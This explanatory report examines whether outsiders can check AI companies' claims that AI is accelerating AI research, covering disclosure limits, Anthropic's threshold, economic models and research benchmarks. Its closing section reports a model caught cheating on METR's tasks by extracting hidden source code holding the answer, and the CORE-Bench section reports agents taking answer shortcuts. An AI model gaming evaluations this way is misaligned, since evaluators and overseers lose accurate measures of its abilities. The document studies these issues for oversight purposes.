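# Can outsiders verify that AI is speeding up AI research when the tools are closed?

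## What is claimed, and what outsiders cannot see

AI research, which much of the literature calls AI R&D, is all the engineering, experiments, data work and safety work that go into developing and improving AI systems. The companies that build the most capable models now use them for part of this work. By late 2026, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and the head of Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini) had all said publicly that AI was speeding up their research.

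A better AI model may help build a still better one, which then helps more, in a loop usually called recursive self-improvement. If the loop runs fast, dangerous abilities could arrive before companies and governments have prepared for them, so people outside the companies have reason to want to know how fast it runs. Mostly they cannot find out, because the newest models are often internal models, which a company uses but has not released to the public, and the records of the work stay inside the company too.

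Even the name of the loop shifts between speakers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, but there the phrase covers AI systems that merely help scientists design, train and debug the next ones. So the two companies may not disagree at all. (Google DeepMind's own report in October had found no significant speed-up.)

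### The steps of the work

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI research into four activities. Researchers first come up with ideas and choose which to test. In one early experiment the paper cites, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers), and in some cases they beat human experts. Researchers then design experiments, which largely means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. They already widely use coding agents, AI programs that write, run and correct code by themselves, for this work.

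The next step is to run the experiments. A small one only requires starting the program. Large ones, especially the training runs in which a model learns from data, are spread over many machines, and someone has to watch for signs of failure and step in. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI helps with this work. Anthropic reports one case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude was given some text and access to the machines, and within about two hours it found the debugging flag responsible. Anthropic estimates that the same work would normally take two to three days. The last step is analysis, in which models draw charts and look for patterns across runs, and the results inform the next round of ideas.

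According to the companies themselves, people still decide what research to pursue. Anthropic sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people set the priorities and judge which results to follow up.

### Four claims that sound alike

"AI is speeding up AI research" can mean at least four things, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

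The most modest claim is that models are capable of doing research tasks. OpenAI made this claim in September when it announced an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

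Automation is the share of AI research work that AI systems do. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. This figure covers only code, which is one part of the research. It also doesn't measure whether research is faster, since a model could write nearly everything while people stay just as busy checking it.

Uplift is how many times faster or more productive a person or team is with AI than they would be without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Uplift is hard to measure because no one can observe what the same team would have produced in the same month without AI.

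Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. Analysts often measure it with a capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. AI-caused acceleration is the part that would disappear if nobody used AI in the research. For example, a company could double its pace by buying more chips, without AI causing any of the acceleration.

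The first three claims can hold while the fourth fails. In an invented example, a company has ten researchers and enough chips to run ten experiments a week. Each researcher takes a week to prepare one experiment, so together they prepare as many as the chips can run. The company then brings in a model that writes four fifths of the code, and each researcher now prepares four experiments a week. The model can do research tasks, it does a large share of the work, and the researchers are four times as fast at their part. But the chips can still run only ten of the forty experiments prepared each week. If those ten are no better than the old ten, the company learns no more per week than before, and its models improve at the same pace.

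Real researchers would pick the most promising ten of the forty, so AI would still speed up progress somewhat, but compute would remain a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues list limited compute among the things that could dampen acceleration, and OpenAI expects its overall pace to lag behind its figures for code and experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers' labour is only one input, so if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold.

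AI research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, objected in May that Anthropic had overlooked this possibility in its February risk report.

### What stays closed

Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only direct evidence from inside AI companies can. Outsiders lack several kinds of this evidence.

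Outsiders lack access to the internal models. Anthropic's chart of code per employee marks Mythos Preview twice, once when staff got access and again at release, so for a time staff were working with a tool that nobody outside could test. Outsiders also lack figures for how much compute a company uses to run its models as researchers. Without those figures, they cannot tell whether a gain took little compute or thousands of agents working around the clock, or how many chips the agents took away from experiments.

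With access to logs, outsiders could see what an agent did and where a person stepped in. Anthropic publishes success rates for Claude's coding sessions, but another copy of Claude judges whether a session succeeded, and outsiders cannot open the session to check that judgment. Outsiders would also need a count of failed experiments to work out how often a model's ideas succeed, and whether people's ideas succeed more often. They would need to know the training methods to trace a jump in capability to its origin, which might be a model's suggestion, a person's insight or better data.

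Companies do publish summaries. A second OpenAI report titled *Research acceleration* (November 2026) sorts its evidence into inputs (such as agent usage and researchers' time), process, and outputs (such as code, experiments and a capabilities index). Readers can see the totals but have to trust that OpenAI counted correctly.

Companies have serious reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Chan and colleagues, who want far more measurement, accept that companies may have to share some measurements only with auditors or key government officials. But outsiders need compute and training information to separate AI's contribution from other factors.

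### Levels of access

How much an outsider can check depends on how far in the company lets them come.

The public has access to released models, papers and the companies' own reports. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Other groups can rerun such tests, but the tests measure capability and provide little evidence about what happens inside a company.

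With trial access, a company lends an evaluator a model, usually before release. This access can be limited, as it was in METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026). METR had the model for ten business days, could see its reasoning, and ran a small number of tests. It based its judgement mostly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Other evaluations have had more access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that, for a risk report earlier in the year, the evaluators used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and saw non-public information about how the companies used them.

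Outsiders with access to documents can read what the company wrote for itself, or a fuller version of what it published. They can test the argument but often not the facts it rests on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February case relied on in-house test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, none of them public. METR had seen some of this material through other projects but still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

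An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to its internal systems or data. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Companies that grant this much access usually keep a redaction right, which lets them remove information from the assessor's report before publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers saw much less of the evidence than the assessors did.

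### A claim precise enough to test

Most public statements about acceleration are too loose to be wrong. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains one that is not. The version in force since 8 July 2026 sets a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic can reach by either of two routes. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. Or there could be "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress (Anthropic's securities filing speaks of "dramatically accelerated progress"), for which the policy sets two conditions:

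1. Anthropic observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect, and the fastest extended rate it has seen, without significant AI contributions to the research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
2. It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity, so that the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

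A footnote defines "double" as two baseline years of progress in one year. Its example measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute multipliers. Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and a compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gives the result of more training compute without using more. Suppose that in a baseline year training compute triples and methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 9-fold (3 × 3), so a year at double pace must bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If training compute still only triples, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of improvement in method (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Anthropic warns that doubling an input, such as researchers' productivity, need not double the rate of progress.

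The wording still leaves room for judgement. The conditions name no index for "aggregate capabilities". "Plausible" is a low standard for showing cause, and the rate to expect without AI is an estimate. "Observe or expect" lets the company meet the threshold on a forecast. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and Cotra took that to mean the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's securities filing changed within days from "may imminently meet" the threshold to having met it, based on what the company expected from future models.

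Anthropic had also revised the threshold twice since February. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met when overall progress holds steady or slows, even if AI makes it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic excluded this case because the policy is meant to catch the onset of a runaway trend. A company whose progress came mostly from AI but was not accelerating could therefore truthfully report that it was below the threshold.

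### What verification would take

Independent verification first requires a defined claim. Anthropic's threshold comes close because it includes a quantity, a baseline and a cause, but such claims are rare. In September, Cotra (2026) complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' statements on the related subject of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove.

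The verifier also needs to see the evidence, including any that weakens the claim. To check a claim of acceleration, they need at least the capability scores of internal models over time, the growth in compute and staff over the same period, and some record of which advances came from whom.

Others have to be able to repeat the method. Cotra, who works at METR, grants that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying. But she does not want them to have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions as well, so they need to see the evidence and the analysis. Publishing both would also let people assess the evaluators and make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. She admits that redactions and limited staff prevent evaluations from being fully repeatable. For example, METR's report on an earlier security incident described its methods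 but left out its prompts and code.

Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers of its risk reports from holding a financial interest in the company. They may not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about the company's conduct. This leaves them fairly free to criticize Anthropic, but less able to show the evidence and reasoning behind their conclusions about whether AI is speeding up AI research, because these often depend on confidential details.

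### Reasons to shade the number

The companies' motives matter mainly because outsiders cannot see everything. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, and they have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI is speeding up their research.

Reporting a large speedup helps AI developers sell their coding agents, especially if their own engineers appear to work several times faster than before. It also attracts researchers who want to work where progress is fastest, and investors who hope to own the company that pulls ahead. It can also support a political argument. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recalls that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, arguing that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors.

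A company can avoid some duties by reporting a low speed-up. A model that crosses Anthropic's threshold counts as "highly capable" under its policy, and Anthropic must submit its risk report on such a model to outside review if the public version is heavily redacted. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it has committed to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Legislators also have less reason to act on a speed-up that companies call moderate.

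There is one documented case of a public figure that sounded lower than the private one. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version, by Brinsa's account. Its best guess was slightly under two, which it thought was more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, but it said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. None of this proves a motive, and 1.97 is less than two, but a reader of the public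 sentence would hardly have guessed how close the number was and had no way to find out.

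## Economic models that connect faster researchers to faster progress

An outsider who cannot check any single figure from an AI company can still check whether several figures are consistent. Suppose a company reports how much faster its staff work, and someone else estimates how much faster its AI models improve. An economic model links the two figures with an equation. If they don't satisfy it, either the equation or at least one of the figures is wrong.

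### Amdahl's law

The simplest equation of this kind comes from computer engineering, where it tells a programmer how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Applied to research, Amdahl's law says that if AI makes a fraction f of the work a times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/a)

times faster. The bottom of the fraction is the time the job now takes, as a share of the time it used to take. Take f = 0.5 and a = 12. The unassisted half still takes half of the old time, the assisted half takes a twenty-fourth of it, and the whole job becomes only about 1.85 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not push the result past 2.

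A twelvefold speedup is a realistic example, because Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of roughly that uplift. If those staff meant only coding, and coding is half of their work, they are less than twice as fast overall. To be ten times as fast overall with a twelvefold speedup on assisted tasks, they would need AI assistance with 98% of their work.

The meaning of "twelve times" therefore matters a great deal. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt separates several meanings that are easy to confuse in a survey. Staff might need four times as long to repeat last week's work without AI, yet AI might still be worth much less to the company than a fourfold gain in speed, because without AI they would have chosen different work. Greenblatt prefers a measure called serial labour acceleration. This is the speed-up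 of everything staff do, including meetings and thinking, that would be worth as much to the company as the AI is. Hiring X times as many people is worth much less than making the existing people X times faster.

### Working back from doubled progress

Cotra works backward from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before to calculate how much faster the researchers must be working.

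The proportional growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the rates for training compute and compute multipliers, which measure improvements in methods. Let s be the share of that growth that comes from compute multipliers. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, doubling the growth rate of effective compute requires better methods to supply their usual share s plus a whole extra year's worth of progress each year. Compute multipliers must therefore grow (1 + s)/s, or 1 + 1/s, times as fast as before. This factor is 3 for s = 1/2 and 2.5 for s = 2/3. The assumption about training compute looks reasonable here, because *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

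Outsiders can estimate s from public data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3, 3.5 or 10 a year. (The 3 covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.) These figures put s between about 0.4 and 0.6, depending on which are combined, so better methods would have to arrive 2.6 to 3.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

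Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that

speed of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute).

Economists call an equation like this, in which inputs multiply and each has a fixed exponent, a Cobb-Douglas function. If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the speed of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra therefore arrives at a labour uplift of 4 to 9. She raises it to perhaps 10 to allow for diminishing returns, and notes that this matches what Anthropic staff say surprisingly well.

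The result depends heavily on the exponents. Greenblatt uses labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and attributes two thirds of progress to methods. With those numbers, a fourfold uplift makes progress 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress takes about a 5.3-fold uplift. He finds a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace takes a 3.7-fold uplift if the exponent is 0.7 and a 21-fold uplift if it is 0.3.

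This allows a check on one of Anthropic's statements. When it reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. In Greenblatt's equation, that implies a labour exponent of about 0.25, which is outside even his wide range. Greenblatt was very sceptical of the estimate. If progress has since doubled while staff reported an uplift of about twelvefold, either the fortyfold estimate was too high or something besides labour made up the difference.

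Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read METR's figures as implying an AI-caused acceleration of 1.7, since METR does not credit AI with all of the speed-up. By Cotra's method, an acceleration of that size requires a labour uplift of roughly 4 to 6. Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with a far more detailed model of its own, though the detail does not help much because the main parameters are guesses. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%. They could not say with confidence what the model had got wrong.

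### Diminishing returns

Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further compute multiplier takes more work. Companies used to offset this by hiring people and buying chips. When AI speeds up discovery, it uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace.

The effort needed to sustain faster progress rises quickly. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that methods have improved threefold a year while research effort (labour and compute together) also grew threefold a year, so each proportional gain in methods required an equal proportional gain in effort. If methods then improve at twice the old rate for six months, this takes twice the effort at the start. By the end, methods are also √3, or 1.7, times further along than they would have been at the old rate, so the effort has to be 1.7 times greater again,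 or about 3.5 times in all. If labour alone supplies the increase, the required uplift under Cotra's equal weights rises from 4 to 12 over the six months.

Progress at three times the old rate over the same six months would require an 81-fold uplift, far more than anything the staff report. The upper end of Cotra's range is therefore hard to reconcile with the staff's own figure, unless the AI-caused part of the acceleration is very recent or experiment compute has also grown faster.

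Diminishing returns also decide whether the loop can keep itself going. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in outside inputs, such as staff and training compute. It occurs when the product of three responses exceeds one:

- how strongly methods respond to research effort, after diminishing returns
- how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI
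- how strongly AI capabilities respond to better methods

They estimate the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, with capabilities measured on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. At those values, the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. For comparison, they spread the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, though they think the return per point has been rising.

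This verdict depends on the estimate of how fast methods improve. If the threefold yearly improvement is replaced with the same paper's tenfold estimate and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and people's labour is only part of research effort.

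As for direct evidence, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR as having observed no diminishing returns at Anthropic strong enough to prevent further acceleration. Readers cannot judge this for themselves because parts of METR's report are redacted.

### Working forward from code

In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated a much smaller uplift, starting from Anthropic's output. The company had reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI speeds up nothing else. In a Cobb-Douglas equation with equal weights for code and other work, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

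He also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. Because of the second assumption, his result changes surprisingly little with how well code can substitute for other research work. If code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers would move time out of coding, and they could produce eight times the code only if AI had made an hour of coding at least 23 times as productive. The time freed for thinking would still make them about 2.75 times as productive overall. If code can instead stand in for almost anything else, they would code nearly all day, a fourfold hourly gain would be enough to explain the extra code, and they would be about 3.1 times as productive overall.

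Kwa then accounts for AI helping less with high-stakes code than with routine code, which lowers the range to 2.3–2.7. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026.

The weak point is using lines of code to measure output, since AI tends to write more lines for the same function. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, which Kwa calls a "sketchy central estimate", the uplift falls to about 2. Some of the code may also be barely useful, because people now build tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, a colleague who thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric, assumes that the code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value. That leaves only about 2.5 times as much useful code as before, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 by Kwa's formula.

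Readers of the note made similar objections. One argued that most of the new code probably belongs to commercial products such as Claude Code, which earn money without speeding up research, and that staff may write more code partly because managers can see it. Another said that people may not divide their time optimally, as Kwa's equation requires to produce a sensible answer. A software developer said his team could now test many more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. One suggestion was to have AI strip every useless line from samples of old and new code and compare how much is left, a test Anthropic could run on its own code but outsiders could not.

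Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 are less contradictory than they look. Kwa's figure is for the spring and for coding only, while Cotra's is for the autumn and covers everything researchers do. In Greenblatt's equation, an uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, well short of doubling. (Kwa himself guesses that doubling would take an uplift of about 3.5, but he leaves out the share of progress that comes from training compute. With that included, the answer is Greenblatt's 5.3.)

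The two estimates conflict if coding is the only source of uplift. A ninefold uplift from coding alone would take 81 times as much code under Kwa's formula. If Cotra is right, AI must now also be speeding up a large part of the thinking, planning and analysis, or experiment compute must have grown.

### Can labour replace compute?

All of these results depend on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a lack of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. In the Cobb-Douglas function, it is exactly 1.

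More labour can save compute if researchers choose their experiments better, or learn from small ones what they used to learn from large ones. But they eventually have to test ideas at scale. Chan and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett when they warn about compute bottlenecks. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already queuing for compute. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic. In a 2025 report, also for Forethought, they judge that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, enough for AI to speed up its own progress even with a fixed supply of chips, though they still consider that fixed supply a major obstacle.

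Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and looked at how much the companies shifted from people to compute in response. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute easy to substitute. They then replaced compute in the model with the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. Because those models kept growing, each such experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at an elasticity of zero extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

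So the same data support both sides, and there are only 27 observations. Another way of calculating compute prices lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

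With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the standard equation reduces to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/a), where a is the labour uplift. This is Amdahl's law with f = 0.5. A twelvefold uplift makes methods improve only 1.85 times as fast, and no uplift can more than double their rate of improvement. The table shows the effect on overall progress when methods supply two thirds of it and both kinds of compute continue on their previous trends.

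| Labour uplift | Elasticity 2.58 | Elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 1.7 |

The dispute hardly matters for an uplift like Kwa's, but with a twelvefold uplift, progress could fall well short of doubling or nearly quadruple, depending on which side is right. The table also implies that if a twelvefold labour uplift did double Anthropic's progress with no extra compute, the elasticity must be at least about 0.7, or about 0.85 if methods account for only half of progress.

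But Anthropic may well have added experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for such an increase in compute brings AI's share below half. In Greenblatt's equation, raising labour and experiment compute by the same factor speeds up methods by that factor, so a labour uplift of 2.5, Kwa's central estimate for the spring, would be enough to double progress. Doubled progress is compatible with an uplift of 2.5 or of 10, depending on how much experiment compute grew, which Anthropic has not published.

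### What only company data could settle

Outsiders would need the training compute of recent models to estimate s precisely. Cunningham and colleagues note that public estimates of this compute become uncertain after 2024, the period in dispute. To test Kwa's estimate, outsiders would need to know how researchers divide their time now and how they divided it before AI, and to measure code by its usefulness instead of its line count. Tadepalli's objection depends on how fast experiment compute has grown.

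Chan and colleagues think companies could fairly easily track researcher headcount, how compute is divided between uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. Recording how researchers spend their time would take somewhat more effort. Outsiders can make only rough estimates of headcount and the division of compute from public sources.

The elasticity of substitution is harder to estimate, because ordinary records don't show what would have happened with a different mix of people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, which would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. A company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both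 doubled, which would be cheaper still.

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of companies' research spending that goes to compute for running AI as a researcher. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but the effect of that growth depends heavily on the starting share. If it started at 0.01%, it would have reached only 1%, whereas if it started at 0.5%, it would have reached half of all research compute, leaving far less for experiments.

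## Benchmarks of AI research skill

The economic models need a figure for how much AI helps researchers. Benchmarks measure only whether an AI model can do a given research task. Outsiders can run these tests on released models.

### Engineering, replication and competitions

RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published in 2024, consists of seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making training code run faster. Each problem comes with a working but mediocre solution, which scores 0, while a strong solution written in advance scores 1. 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents tried out ideas much faster than the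 experts did but gained less from extra time.

Those models date from 2024, and METR has since added the RE-Bench problems to the larger suite it uses to measure time horizons. A newer benchmark, *ARE-bench* (2026), tests agents in real researchers' sessions and workspaces.

Other benchmarks test whether a model can repeat existing research. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, which meant understanding each paper, writing all the code and running the experiments. They worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 small requirements that can be graded individually. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%, and no model beat the machine-learning PhDs who attempted part of the test. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends this approach to other sciences.

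*CORE-Bench* (2024) is easier because the agent gets the paper's code and data. It has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. The benchmark has 270 tasks from 90 papers, at three levels of difficulty, and its first specialised agent solved 60% at the easiest level. At the hardest level, the agent gets only a README file for instructions. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded scores of 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27% for GPT-5 at that level, both running in the benchmark's own agent program.

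A year later the test was saturated, with top scores too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the test, and several other agents missed only one.

They corrected the benchmark after reading logs of what the agents had done. They found errors in 15 of the 45 original tasks, such as wrong answers in the key, and shortcuts in 20, such as reading the answer from a file left over from an earlier run. These faults had been hard to spot because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them. The scores also depended heavily on the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks in the benchmark's own scaffold and 95% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding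 program, so an outsider who picks the wrong scaffold can greatly underestimate a model.

CORE-Bench also draws only on projects whose code was already known to run, a limitation that *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out. In some fields, more than half of published results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data. A perfect score on reproducible papers doesn't show that an agent can recognise when a result fails to reproduce.

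*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. It compares each agent's entry with the published competition results to determine which medal the entry would have earned. The best setup, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, reached at least bronze level in 16.9% of the competitions. *The FM Agent* (2025) reported a system that beat every rival in its comparison on every measure. But Kaggle entrants start with a dataset and a score to improve, whereas researchers have to decide what to work on and how to tell whether it worked.

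### How METR estimates a time horizon

A score of 21% on one benchmark can't be compared directly with a score of 17% on another. METR measures the difficulty of every task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the time horizon is not how long the model itself works.

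METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who tested the task. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

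Suppose a model attempts 56 tasks once each, with these results:

| Human time | Tasks | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 4 hours | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 1 | 25% |

From each row to the next, the human time quadruples and the odds of success fall by a factor of three, from 9:1 to 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3. A logistic curve has this pattern, so it fits all four rows. The 50% horizon is 4 hours, and the 80% horizon, where the odds are 4:1, is about 42 minutes.

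Suppose the model solves one more of the 16-hour tasks. Refitting the curve then raises the 50% horizon from 4 hours to about 6.1. One more success on a 15-minute task would have left it almost unchanged, at 3.9 hours. A few long tasks therefore have a large influence on a strong model's result.

Real results are less tidy than the example. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

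### Longer horizons, wider intervals

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and finds that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). On the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days.

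By the end of the winter, METR called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the times humans need for those are more often guesses.

In March METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the model to its public chart in May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

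Cheating made the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it based this on the general trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

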